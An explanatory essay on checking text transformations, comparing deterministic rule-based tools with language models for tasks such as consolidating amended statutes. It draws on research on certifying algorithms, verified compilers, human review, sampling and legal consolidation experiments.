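An error from a language model is less help in finding others than an error from a deterministic tool. If the model changed "30 days" to "60 days" in section 12, an editor has no rule to read that would show where else it did so. The errors aren't entirely random, since some documents contain far more of them than others and larger models often repeat the same wrong answer. But an editor would have to find these patterns by experiment, and a new prompt or model version could change them.

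Correcting a rule fixes all future cases at once, but past cases are easy to fix only if the office still has the source texts. It can normally correct the text of a statute, because the old version and the amending act both survive, but it could not correct a scan whose original had been shredded.

A deterministic tool's first error may still go unnoticed for a long time. The Xerox scanner bug went unrecognized for eight years, and spreadsheets were still turning gene names into dates 18 years after the first published warning. Searching for known errors takes little effort, but someone has to decide to do it.

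### What rules cost

Most of the work in using a rule-based tool comes before it handles its first case. Someone has to study the material, write a pattern for each kind of change, and decide what should happen when two patterns apply to the same text. Running the tool then takes little computing power. Nikolov and colleagues found that the steps of Google's code migrations that did not use a model tended to need much less of it. Writing rules therefore makes most sense for changes that recur many times in the same form.

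The difficulty is that the commonest forms account for only part of the work. Suppose amending instructions come in 10,000 forms, and the second most common form appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. The share of instructions that the n commonest forms cover is then

coverage(n) = (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10,000)

In an invented example, 10 rules cover 30 percent of instructions, 100 rules cover 53 percent, and 1,000 rules cover 76 percent, so each tenfold increase in rules adds about 23 percentage points. Many kinds of text have a similar long tail of rare cases, and rules for those cases are also harder to test because examples are scarce.

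Google's engineers needed to update old test files to a newer version of JUnit, a testing library for Java. The job is fairly simple for a person, but they judged a purely rule-based conversion infeasible because there were too many edge cases. Google already had a rule-based tool for removing code left over from finished experiments, but it worked only on C++ and missed some cases.

Rules also need maintenance, because languages, file formats and drafting habits change. A new rule that fills a gap can conflict with an old one, so editors need to retest the existing rules after each addition. If an office stops doing this work, it may not notice the resulting errors for some time, especially if its tool leaves text unchanged when no rule matches it.

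### Are rule-based tools "always correct"?

Nikolov and colleagues write that tools based on syntax trees have the advantage of being "always correct". They put the phrase in quotation marks themselves, and in context they are contrasting these tools with language models, whose output can change with a new prompt or model version. The claim is mostly fair as a statement about execution.

A deterministic tool can follow its rule correctly and still produce an error because the rule is wrong. Excel applied its date rule as designed when it turned SEPT2 into 2 September. A tool can also fail to follow its rule, as the Xerox bug shows.

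One of Google's own migrations included a rule that could go wrong. Engineers were replacing Joda-Time, an older Java library for dates and times, with Java's standard one, which has no equivalent of Joda's "interval". Their guidelines were to use a general-purpose "range" instead. A Joda interval includes its starting moment but excludes its end, whereas a range can include or exclude either, so the engineers told the model to choose the matching kind.

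A programmer writing a syntax-tree rule for the same change could easily overlook this and produce ranges that include both ends. The tool would apply the rule exactly as written in every file, and the new code would compile. A booking system might then reject a meeting that starts at 10:00 because another one ends at 10:00. Every converted interval would have the same fault, and only a test of an interval's exact end would reveal it.

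## How can a transformed text be checked, and what does the checking cost?

An office can rely on a transformed text either because it trusts the person or program that produced it, or because someone has checked the text. That trust rests on a record of good results or on a proof that the program is correct, and much of it is lost when the person or program changes. Checking the text works the same way whether it came from a clerk, a script or a language model. But someone has to check every new text, so it matters how much work each check takes.

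Computer scientists have studied this choice for decades, often in compilers, which translate source code into instructions for a processor. This kind of text transformation has high stakes, because a fault in the compiler can break a correct program without changing its source code.

### Answers that come with evidence

A certifying algorithm takes an input x and returns an output y with a witness w, which is evidence that y is correct (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, *Certifying Algorithms*, 2010). A separate and usually much simpler program, the checker, accepts x, y and w only if w proves that y is correct for x.

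Their first example amounts to a seating problem. Some dinner guests have quarrelled, and the host wants to know whether two tables are enough to separate every quarrelling pair. An ordinary program answers yes or no, and the host has to trust the answer. A certifying program supports a "yes" with a seating plan, which anyone can check one quarrel at a time. It supports a "no" with a ring of quarrels among an odd number of guests, such as Ann with Ben, Ben with Carla, and Carla with Ann. Guests around the ring would have to alternate between tables, which is impossible with an odd number. To check this, the host doesn't need to know how the program found the ring, or even that every impossible case contains one.

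The checker shows only whether this particular answer is right, which is often far easier than showing that the program has no bugs. McConnell and colleagues add that, besides having a simple checker, the user must be able to understand why the witness proves the answer.

For a consolidated statute, the witness could be a list of edits. If an amending act raises the penalty in section 12(2), the list has one entry giving the place, the old text "£500", the new text "£750" and the provision that requires the change. A checker applies the list to the old statute and compares the result with the new one, character by character. If they match, the statute has no changes outside the list, and an editor can check one entry against the amending act instead of rereading the whole statute. The match doesn't show that the listed edits are correct or that none are missing, so the editor still has to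 judge both.

### Checking each translation

Researchers found it very hard to prove compilers correct, and even a minor revision to a compiler meant redoing the proof. In *Translation Validation* (1998), Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed checking each translation instead of proving the compiler correct. An analyser compares the source program with the compiled one. If it can show that the compiled program correctly implements the source, it produces a proof, which a very small proof checker confirms. Otherwise it produces a counterexample, a scenario in which the two programs behave differently.

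The difficult part is defining what counts as the same behaviour. In one example, a program reads a number, such as 3, and counts down to 1 before it reads another. Each count is a single step in the source language. The compiled version takes several steps, and partway through them its variables hold values that correspond to nothing in the source. The analyser therefore compares the two programs at only one point in each pass through the loop.

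Statutes raise a similar problem when sections move. If an amending act inserts a new section 13 and renumbers the rest, comparing the old and new versions by section number will show a difference in section 14 and every section after it. A validator has to match old section 13 with new section 14, compare their wording, and confirm that every cross-reference uses the new numbers. It can do this because renumbering follows a fixed rule, whereas no comparable rule defines when a list of billing codes correctly represents a clinical note.

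### Proving the tool once

A verified compiler comes with a proof that covers every program it will ever compile. The best-known example is CompCert, which handles a large subset of the C language and which Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, described in 2009. The property to prove is:

for every S and C, if Comp(S) = OK(C), then S ≈ C

Here S is a source program, C is the compiled code, and S ≈ C means that C behaves as S prescribes. The compiler may also return an error, in which case the property holds automatically. Leroy points out that a useless compiler that always failed would therefore count as verified. The proof rules out incorrect code produced without an error, but ordinary testing is still needed to check which programs the compiler can handle.

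The CompCert compiler took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in Coq, a program for writing and checking proofs. The correctness proof made up 76 percent of those lines. CompCert's compiled code ran 12 percent slower on average than code from the GCC compiler at its second optimization level.

Leroy proved only some parts of the compiler directly. One step assigns a program's variables to the processor's few storage slots so that variables in use at the same time never share one. This resembles the seating problem with more tables. A fast method exists but is hard to prove correct, so CompCert runs it unproved, checks each result with a small proved validator, and stops if the check fails. Leroy shows that an unproved producer combined with a proved validator gives guarantees as strong as those of a proved compiler. The argument doesn't depend on what the producer is, so it would also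 hold for a language model. The guarantee reduces coverage, because a rejected output leaves the case undone.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers, and compared what the compiled programs printed. When the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program. One version of GCC compiled a comparison so that 1 counted as greater than 255.

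CompCert also had bugs that silently produced wrong code, but they were in the unproved parts that read its input and write its output. *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes the researchers' finding that about six years of processor time spent on testing revealed no wrong-code errors in the version under development in early 2011. A proved tool for editing statutes would have similar unproved parts, such as the step that reads a scanned or badly formatted act.

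### What the everyday checks catch

Most offices will not prove anything about their tools, but they have cheaper checks. These run roughly from the most to the least dependable.

An editor can list the passages that are allowed to change, and a program can then compare the old and new texts to confirm that everything else is identical. The comparison takes less than a second and catches any change outside the list, including a grammar edit that looks like an improvement. It misses errors inside a permitted passage, such as the wrong amount for a new penalty, and required changes that nobody made. If the amending act gives the exact new words, the program can check those too. The method is little use for clinical coding, because almost none of the original wording survives.

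Counts and totals must often match before and after a transformation, so comparing them can catch errors. When a ledger is reorganized but its entries should stay the same, an error in any single amount will change the total. However, swapping two amounts doesn't change the total, and changing a deadline from 30 days to 60 doesn't affect any count.

A schema describes the permitted structure of a document, for example that every section must have a number and every penalty must have an amount. It rejects a date such as 30 February, but it accepts a penalty of £750,000 even if the original amount was £750. In clinical coding, a schema check can confirm that a code exists, but not that the patient has the disease.

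Engineers usually check code by compiling it and running tests. A compiler rejects references to things that don't exist, and tests run the program on chosen inputs. Neither reveals a fault that appears only on an input nobody thought to try, such as a meeting that starts at the exact moment another ends. Yang and colleagues concluded that fixed test suites were not enough even for compilers, which have many users and large collections of tests. Their own method suits code migration well because engineers can run the old and new programs on the same random inputs and investigate every difference, without working out the right answer for each input. Most statutes can't be checked this way because nobody can run them.

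Round-trip checks need less preparation, but they pass a document that was never edited and miss errors that cancel out. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), who introduced DELEGATE-52 in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, assume that language models seldom make an error and then exactly reverse it. They inspected low-scoring documents by hand and found real losses. This suggests that the test gives few false alarms, but doesn't show how many errors the test misses.

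Errors that cancel out in a round trip are more likely in a rule-based converter, because the same person often writes the code for both directions. Suppose a programmer wrongly assumes that British dates put the month first. The tool converts 03/04/2026, which means 3 April in Britain, to "March 4, 2026" and then back to 03/04/2026. Every date passes the round-trip check even though nearly every converted date is wrong.

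### Similarity scores and model judges

A similarity score measures how much two texts have in common, so it is a poor guide where small changes matter. If a statute of 50,000 characters loses the word "not" and the space after it, 99.99 percent of the characters remain. Correctly renumbering the sections would lower the score much more.

Some measures are meant to compare meaning instead. An embedding turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar numbers. A model judge is a language model instructed to rate a text, here on whether it means the same as the original.

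Laban and colleagues tested whether such general measures could replace DELEGATE-52's own scoring programs, which parse each document. They took 9,851 results from their experiment, spread across domains and score levels, and calculated the rank correlation between each measure and the parsed scores. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relation.

GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, did best, with a correlation of 0.634. Many of these cases were easy, because a document that has lost half its length is obviously damaged. Among roughly 4,600 harder cases, where the two texts differed in length by no more than 20 percent, the judge's correlation fell to 0.474, and several simpler measures reached about 0.40. Squaring the judge's correlations shows that it captured about 40 percent of the variance in the parsed scores across all cases and about 22 percent in the harder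 ones.

Character-based scores dropped too much for harmless changes, such as a new layout. The judges and embeddings gave scores that were too high to documents that looked right but contained serious errors, which is the more dangerous fault in a check. The best judge cost about $4 per 1,000 judgments, which is cheap for an office with a few hundred documents but would have roughly doubled the budget of the full experiment.

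This result may not apply to all model judges. The researchers used their own parsers as the standard, so a judge was penalized for noticing anything the parsers missed. The judge also had to compare two long documents and summarize the comparison in a single number. A model, especially one newer than GPT-5.4, may do better at the much narrower task of checking whether one listed edit carries out one instruction. A judge can still misread an instruction the same way the producer did, and its approval is then no evidence that the edit is correct.

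### What human reviewers miss

Human review is slow and inconsistent, but a person can notice problems that nobody designed a check for, such as an amendment that contradicts the next section. Much of the recent evidence on reviewing machine-written drafts comes from medicine, where software now writes notes from recorded consultations.

*For the record*, a review of research on these tools, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent. Omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. In simulations, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

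Doctors differ widely in how much AI-generated documentation they correct. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British general practitioners who use such tools, 44 percent said they find errors in 10 to 30 percent of the documentation. Forty-one percent correct nearly all of the documentation, and 16 percent correct a tenth or less. About half considered the errors minor or insignificant. These figures can include only errors the doctors noticed.

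Researchers have to plant errors to measure how many people miss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
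|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In the mammogram experiment, even the most experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence is called automation bias. The review describes it as plausible that fluent text makes the bias worse, but reports no study that tested this directly. The suggestion in the mammogram experiment was only a category, so the bias doesn't require persuasive prose.

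These rates will not carry over to statutes. An editor can compare the new wording with an exact instruction, while a radiologist has to interpret an image, so errors should be easier for the editor to catch. But the initial run of correct suggestions resembles what an editor often sees from a good model. An editor who works out the change before looking at the model's version is less exposed to this bias, but the office then loses much of the time it hoped to save. Showing the editor a list of edits takes less effort and at least directs attention to the words that changed.

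### How many clean samples are enough?

An office that can't check every text may check a random sample. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still leaves a 5 percent chance of a clean sample is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After n clean samples, the office can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. The last column of the table assumes that each check takes 4.5 minutes, the time clinicians needed per draft, and that a working week has 37.5 hours.

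| Clean samples | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 | 2¼ hours |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 3 days |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 6 weeks |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 60 weeks |

To show that a process makes fewer than one error in 10,000 cases, one person would have to check about 30,000 samples and find no errors, which would take more than a year. A single error among the 30,000 would raise the upper bound on the error rate to about 1 in 6,300.

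The calculation assumes that the reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer catches a share s of them, the bound becomes 3/(s × n). With a reviewer who catches half the errors, the office needs 60,000 clean samples. With one who catches about one in five, the rate at which the least experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions, the office needs 150,000.

The error rate also depends on the unit being counted. One error per 10,000 sections would leave about 2 percent of 200-section acts with an error. The sample must also resemble the texts that will be transformed. A sample of simple substitutions gives no bound on the error rate for acts that divide and renumber whole parts, and a new model version generally requires a new sample. Even a perfect sample only estimates the number of errors and doesn't correct those in the unread texts.

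Sampling makes most sense for checks that a program can't do. A computer can quickly compare 30,000 pairs of texts for changes outside the permitted passages, so an office can run that comparison on every pair and reserve its reviewers for the passages that did change.

### When reading a rule can replace samples

An editor can predict what a deterministic tool will do with a new case by reading its rules. For example, the penalty rule for section 12(2) stops unless "£500" occurs there exactly once, so an editor who has read it knows how it will treat any version of the act, including future ones. An editor can't know this about a language model, however many error-free samples they have checked.

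If a tool has 100 such rules, an office could read each one and test it on three cases, including one that the rule should reject. The office would then check 300 cases instead of 30,000. A few cases per rule can be enough because a faulty rule tends to fail in many cases at once.

Someone can check a transformation by reading its rule instead of sampling its output only if they can see and understand the rule, the program follows it correctly, and the input contains nothing unexpected. Owners of Xerox machines, for example, could not read the code that swapped digits, and some files of COVID-19 results were too large for the system transferring them.

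Rules can also interfere with each other. For example, a rule that renumbers sections may run before one that looks for section 12 by its old number. A hundred rules form 4,950 pairs, too many to examine by eye, so a large set of rules still needs tests on real documents, especially unusual ones.

Some rules leave the hard part to judgement. "Assign the code for the main reason for admission" is short and clear, but someone reading it learns almost nothing about how a program will handle a patient with three serious conditions. If a program is said to apply such a rule, a checker has to sample its output, just as with a language model, even if the program gives the same answer every time.

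### Proofs are getting cheaper

A formal proof can show that a program follows its rules, which otherwise has to be assumed. Until recently, such proofs took so much work that they were limited to a few critical systems. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

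In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. Claude also found bugs that had escaped detection for years. The proofs total 180 million lines according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), and a billion according to *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026).

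That is too much for anyone to read, but no one has to. Before the project, Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that writing proofs suits language models unusually well, because a small proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. As in a certifying algorithm, the proof serves as the witness, so the model can be unreliable as long as the checker is trustworthy. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026) reports another result from the same autumn, in which Claude wrote a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days.

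EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the guarantees for the 123 libraries apply only to 239 specific ways of running the code, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system. Within those limits, the programs will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A program that meets this standard can still replace the wrong penalty in a statute.

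As proofs become easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes the hard part. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has already moved to the specification, the precise statement of what a program should do. Their employer, a formal verification company, has an interest in that view, but Leroy raised much the same concern about CompCert, where the proof depends on a formal description of C that might not match how programmers use the language.

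A useful specification for a consolidation tool would be that, for every statute and every list of edits, the output differs from the input only where the list specifies a change. This is short and precise, and given the work on the 123 libraries, proving that a tool meets it now looks practical. It would be much harder to specify that the list contains exactly the changes Parliament ordered, because amending acts are written in ordinary English.

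## What has been found in legal consolidation?

Drafters write amending acts in ordinary language but use only a small part of it. Mador-Haim and Hershowitz (2023), in *Executing United States Bills into Law*, collected 284,094 amending phrases from American federal bills of 2005 to 2018. With quoted text and numbers set aside, 130 words covered 97.3 percent of the phrases. Language this regular seems well suited to automatic processing, and researchers have been writing programs for it since the 1990s. Their results have depended at least as much on the input files as on the method.

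### One amendment, step by step

A French law of 24 October 2022 changed the conditions for becoming a judge of a commercial court. Silber (2023), in *Towards an Automatic Consolidation of French Law*, uses it to show what a consolidation program has to do. Under article L723-4 of the Commercial Code, candidates had to be registered as voters with "the chambers of commerce and industry and the chambers of trade and crafts". The new law replaces the second "and" in point 1° of the article with "or". Read literally, this means one of the two registrations is now enough.

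1. The program locates the provision. It needs article L723-4 as it stood when the law appeared in the official journal on 25 October 2022, which is the version of 13 October 2021.
2. It finds the phrase. A search that stopped at the first "and" would produce "chambers of commerce or industry", so the program has to count.
3. It replaces that one word and copies the rest.
4. It records the date. The law took effect the day after publication, so the new version starts on 26 October 2022. The program keeps the old version too, because a court may need it for earlier events.

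The same law gives the article a new part II, which mentions a "trade directory". From 1 January 2023, a later paragraph of the law replaces those words with the name of a new national register. The 2021 version has no part II to amend, so the January version has to build on the October one.

Suppose an editor or a model writes "trades directory" by mistake in the October version. A program that searches for "trade directory" to make the second change then finds nothing and stops, which at least reveals the mistake. If the mistake is in another sentence of part II, the program makes the second change and copies the mistake into the January version.

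A correct legal text from the wrong year can still give the wrong answer. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 13 language models on Thai legal questions with known court outcomes, giving them the relevant sections either in their current wording or in the wording in force at the time. For sections that had since been amended, 59.2 percent of answers agreed with the court when the models had the old wording, compared with 57.6 percent when they had the current wording. For sections that had since been repealed, the figures were 58.4 and 53.9 percent. The drop in agreement came from amendments that changed the rule itself. The models still cited the right sections, so checking the citations would not have revealed the problem.

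### What rule-based programs have achieved

*Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes* (Prior, Hof and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2008, Ogawa, Inagaki and Toyama applied amendments to Japanese statutes with 99.47 percent accuracy, using only 16 regular expressions, which are search patterns that can match variable text such as any section number. A Greek team adapted the approach in 2016 and reached 37.1 percent, or 59.4 percent with manual corrections. The Japanese program read structured XML, while the Greek one had to extract its text from inconsistent PDFs. Greek drafters also vary their wording more.

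*Formalizing and automating regulatory document versioning* (Huynh, 2023), a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, separated reading an amending instruction from applying it. Huynh translated the instructions into a machine-readable form by hand, and a program applied them. The program handled 317 of 334 instructions from United Nations vehicle regulations correctly (95 percent). Seven of the 17 failures involved pictures or footnotes, which the program did not support. It did much worse on 245 instructions from American vehicle regulations, mainly because the files didn't label deeply nested subdivisions, a problem that accounted for 79 failures.

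Drafting mistakes caused three of the United Nations failures. In one amendment, the drafter left out the dots that mean "the rest of this paragraph stays". A person can see that the rest should stay, but a program that follows the exact instruction deletes it. The French law above also corrected an error in an earlier law, which had left the phrase "Who were not were subject to" in the Commercial Code.

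Silber's program, Legistix, reads an amending law and writes a short program that makes the changes. It can automate 93 percent of the operations that French officials had done by hand, and some of the remaining cases are ambiguous even to a person. The 93 percent is closer to a measure of coverage than of accuracy, since it doesn't show how many of the automated changes were right.

### The program in the US House of Representatives

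The largest rule-based system with published results belongs to the US House of Representatives. Since 1929, House committees have had to show how each bill they send forward would change existing law. For a large bill, experts could spend weeks applying thousands of amendments by hand. An earlier program matched whole phrases, so every new phrase needed a new pattern.

Its replacement, the Comparative Print Suite, uses a grammar that gives each word a role and combines the roles into a command. For example, an instruction to strike "or" at the end of subparagraph (C) becomes a command that removes the word only from that position. A few hundred words can combine into a very large number of instructions, so a grammar handles rare phrasings better than a list of complete patterns does.

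The grammar also covers how often a phrase may occur. If a bill strikes the word "President" without adding "each place it appears", the program issues a warning or an error if the word occurs more than once. Mador-Haim and Hershowitz ran the program on all the amendments in bills from the 117th Congress (2021 and 2022).

| Outcome | Amendments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 134,254 | 69.1% |
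| Law or provision not found | 23,976 | 12.3% |
| Provision found, but the change failed | 21,905 | 11.3% |
| Instruction not understood | 10,670 | 5.5% |
| Not explained | 3,346 | 1.7% |

The program failed on almost a third of the amendments, but seldom because of the language. Most of the missing provisions were in laws that the database didn't contain. When a change failed, the words to be replaced were often not in the statute, because of faulty data or a drafter's typing error. The program reports such cases to its users, who can then correct the bill before it becomes law. The table doesn't show how many of the completed amendments were correct, so it can't be used to estimate silent failures.

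Staff found the program useful early on. The Office of the Clerk's *Comparative Print Project* (2020) quotes a committee lawyer who spent about 45 minutes preparing a comparison by hand, then saw the program do it in 10 seconds. By July 2026, more than 400 House staff had access to the edition that shows how a bill would change the law, according to the Office of the Clerk's *Comparative Print Suite* (2026). More than 70 Senate staff were using it in a pilot.

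However, the House program shows what a bill would do and does not produce the official text. As of 2023, the Office of the Law Revision Counsel did not use the program to maintain the United States Code, because that work includes editorial decisions that need human judgement.

### Which text is the law?

In several countries the consolidated text has no legal force, although nearly everyone reads it. In France, only the original act and the later amending acts are authentic. Officials prepare the consolidated versions by hand for the government website Légifrance, and Silber notes that even the people who draft new laws work from them. Germany's free government website is not authoritative either. LawVM's *Finland* explains that Finlex, the country's online service, offers its consolidated texts for information only. In the United States, Congress has enacted some parts of the United States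 Code as law, and bills amend those parts directly. Other bills amend separate acts.

An error in a non-binding text doesn't change the law, but people can still suffer from it until someone corrects it. In October 2019, a German court banned evening and Sunday afternoon matches at a new football stadium in Freiburg. Prior and colleagues report that the court had relied on noise limits that a revised regulation had replaced two years earlier, and that the new limits allowed five more decibels. Delays in updating the text cause the same kind of harm. One German data protection act took effect in May 2024, and its changes were still missing from the government's consolidated text in July 2025.

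Official texts also contain errors, which complicates any experiment that uses them as the right answer. LawVM (2026) is a rule-based research program that takes the original version of a Finnish statute and applies every later amending act in order. By April 2026 it had rebuilt 690 statutes, and about 420 of them (61 percent) were identical to the official text on Finlex. On average, 0.65 percent of the characters differed. The 690 are a favourable selection because the project kept only those it could rebuild in full, out of Finland's 3,591 amended statutes. In at least 77 cases, the project traced a difference to an error in the official version. LawVM's *Artifacts* therefore treats similarity to Finlex as only a rough guide and relies on checking the differences against the original acts.

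### A French finance bill

Language models can write the amended text directly, without search patterns. Etcheverry, Real and Chavallard tried this in *Algorithm for Automatic Legislative Text Consolidation* (2025), using France's finance bill for 2024 while parliament was still debating it. By mid-December 2023, the bill made 1,399 simple changes to 606 articles of law. They trained an open model with 13 billion parameters on examples of consolidation and compared it with GPT-4.

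The team's own model could process only 49.8 percent of the cases, because many prompts were too long and some articles contained tables. It got 63.2 percent of those right, or about 31 percent of all cases. GPT-4 could process 91.3 percent and got 61.4 percent of those right, or 56 percent of all cases. On the shorter cases that both models could process, GPT-4 was right 73.6 percent of the time. The comparison may favour GPT-4 slightly, because the team produced the reference texts by correcting GPT-4's output.

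Earlier tests with three sizes of the open model showed two kinds of failure. In difficult cases, the smallest model tended to return the article unamended. The middle-sized model was usually more accurate, with a median of 0.5 wrong words per article compared with 2 for the smallest, but it sometimes invented text, which raised its average to 13.5 wrong words, compared with 10 for the smallest. An office can easily detect an unchanged article, but invented text is harder to spot.

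### The German experiment

Prior and colleagues ran a more detailed experiment on four major German codes. They compared daily snapshots of the government's website from 2019 to 2025 to find every change, then matched the changes to amending acts in 140 documents of the Federal Law Gazette. This produced 908 pairs, each an amendment and a paragraph it changed. GPT-4.1 extracted the amendments from the gazette's PDFs, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini rewrote the paragraphs. The researchers scored only the amended paragraphs so that unamended ones could not inflate the results.

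They also tested 117 chains, in which the model applied an average of 2.79 amendments, using each output as the starting point for the next. The table gives the share of exact matches and the BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning.

| Code | Single amendments: exact match | Single amendments: BERTScore | Chains: exact match | Chains: BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Code | 59.3% | 0.956 | 5 of 9 | 0.959 |
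| Criminal Code | 75.9% | 0.977 | 8 of 28 | 0.965 |
| Commercial Code | 52.8% | 0.977 | 10 of 37 | 0.976 |
| Income Tax Act | 30.2% | 0.990 | 1 of 43 | 0.978 |
| All | 50.3% | 0.978 | 24 of 117 (20.5%) | 0.973 |

If each step of an average chain had an independent 50.3 percent chance of success, about 15 percent of the chains would have matched the official text. The actual result was a little better, but four out of five chains still ended with a different text.

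### Why BERTScore hardly moved

BERTScore gives each word an embedding, or list of numbers, that depends on its context. For every word in the output, it finds the most similar word in the reference text, and it averages these similarities to get P. It then does the same from the reference to the output to get R, and combines the two:

BERTScore = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a model writes "may" where the law says "must" in a 200-word paragraph. If the other 199 words match perfectly and the wrong word still has a similarity of 0.6, precision and recall are both 199.6/200, and the score is 0.998. In practice, the neighbouring words would also score slightly lower, because their similarities depend on context. Changing an obligation to a permission lowers the score about as much as substituting a harmless synonym.

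In the German results, the Income Tax Act had the highest BERTScore but by far the fewest exact matches. Among the chains, ranking the four codes by BERTScore gives the exact reverse of ranking them by exact matches. Paragraph length is a likely reason, because a longer paragraph has more opportunities for an error, but one wrong word lowers its score less.

A program that returned the old text unchanged would also score well. *VersionRAG* (2025) gives an example from British legislation in which an amendment changed 4 of 351 lines. The old text would have 98.9 percent of the lines correct but would lack the amendment. A similarity score for consolidation is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also report the score of the unamended text.

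Exact match has the opposite fault, because it counts a misplaced comma as a failure. To find out how serious the differences were, Prior and colleagues had a legal expert grade 100 randomly chosen mismatches as if the generated text were the law.

| Legal effect of the difference | Mismatches |
|---|---|
| Cosmetic | 13 |
| Minimal, meaning effectively unchanged | 14 |
| Limited or technical | 24 |
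| Material change within the section | 36 |
| Major or rights-critical, such as "may" for "must" | 12 |
| Puts the validity of the law at risk | 0 |

The published figures add up to 99. If these mismatches are typical of the single amendments, about 24 percent of all rewritten paragraphs had a material or more serious error, and about 6 percent had a rights-critical one. The expert also judged that 78 of the 100 differences would need at most a local fix. That estimate doesn't include finding each error, which is likely to take longer than changing a word.

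The German experiment probably understates how well current language models would perform. GPT-4.1-mini was a small model even in 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced it. Extraction from the gazette's multi-column pages also garbled some amendments before they reached the model, which the researchers believe explains much of the poor result for the Income Tax Act. The reference texts had faults too, because no official record of past versions exists and the government's website can be late, so a correct paragraph could count as a mismatch. A repeat with a current model and clean input would very likely give a higher rate of exact matches, but these figures don't show how much higher.

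### Returning the law from memory

Older models sometimes reproduced a statute from their training data instead of the one in the prompt. *BLT* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) tested this by making one small change to a subsection of the United States Code, such as adding one to a number or turning "shall" into "may". The changed text was put in the prompt, and the model was asked to quote that subsection exactly.

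In 1,000 such prompts, GPT-4-turbo returned the original wording 44 times, Claude 2.1 17 times, GPT-4o 10 times and Google's chat-bison 4 times. A lawyer relying on that output would be reading the law as it stood before the amendment. Quoting the wrong subsection was a more common error in this test.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because all four models are long out of date. Additional training on examples of the task raised even the older GPT-3.5-turbo from 56 to 100 percent on this test. However, a model that generates a statute directly can reproduce an earlier version it memorized in training, a risk that doesn't arise when a program copies the text. The risk is greatest for famous statutes, which appear many times in training data.

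### Why these figures are not a contest

It is tempting to rank the systems by their headline figures, but each figure counts something different.

| System | Method | Input | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2008 | Rules | Structured XML | Accuracy | 99.47% |
| Greece, 2016 | Rules | Inconsistent PDFs | Accuracy, before and after manual correction | 37.1%, 59.4% |
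| Legistix, France | Rules | Official databases | Operations the program can automate | 93% |
| US House | Rules | XML bills | Amendments completed, correct or not | 69.1% |
| LawVM, Finland | Rules | Selected statutes | Whole statutes identical to the official text | 61% |
| GPT-4, France | Model | One finance bill | Correct articles, out of all cases | 56% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, Germany | Model | Text extracted from PDFs | Amended paragraphs identical to the official text | 50.3% |

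Which program ranks higher can depend on whether accuracy is counted per amendment or per statute. A program that applied 99 percent of amendments correctly would reproduce only about 60 percent of statutes that had each received 50 amendments (0.99⁵⁰). LawVM's 61 percent could therefore reflect much more accurate work on each amendment than Legistix's 93 percent, or less accurate work, depending on how many amendments the statutes had.

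When the House program can't find a provision or a phrase, it reports the failure. The model in the German experiment instead returned a finished paragraph whether or not it had applied the amendment correctly, and only comparison with the official text revealed the errors. An office consolidating a new act can't make that comparison, because it is producing the official text itself.

### Three methods on the same task

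*Detecting Transitional Provisions in EU Legislation with Hybrid AI for Better Regulation* (Vagnoni and Palmirani, 2025) provides a more direct comparison, although it covers only the dating step of consolidation. EU laws often contain clauses such as "It shall apply from 1 January 2020", sometimes with a different date for certain articles. The study uses three methods to find these clauses in 15,286 regulations and directives: a set of regular expressions, spaCy (a software library that recognizes dates and grammatical patterns), and a language model. It checks the results against official EU metadata.

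Precision is the share of detected clauses that were real, and recall is the share of real clauses that the method found. F1 combines the two with the same formula as BERTScore.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Processing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.70 | about 5 minutes |
| spaCy | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.64 | about 3 hours |
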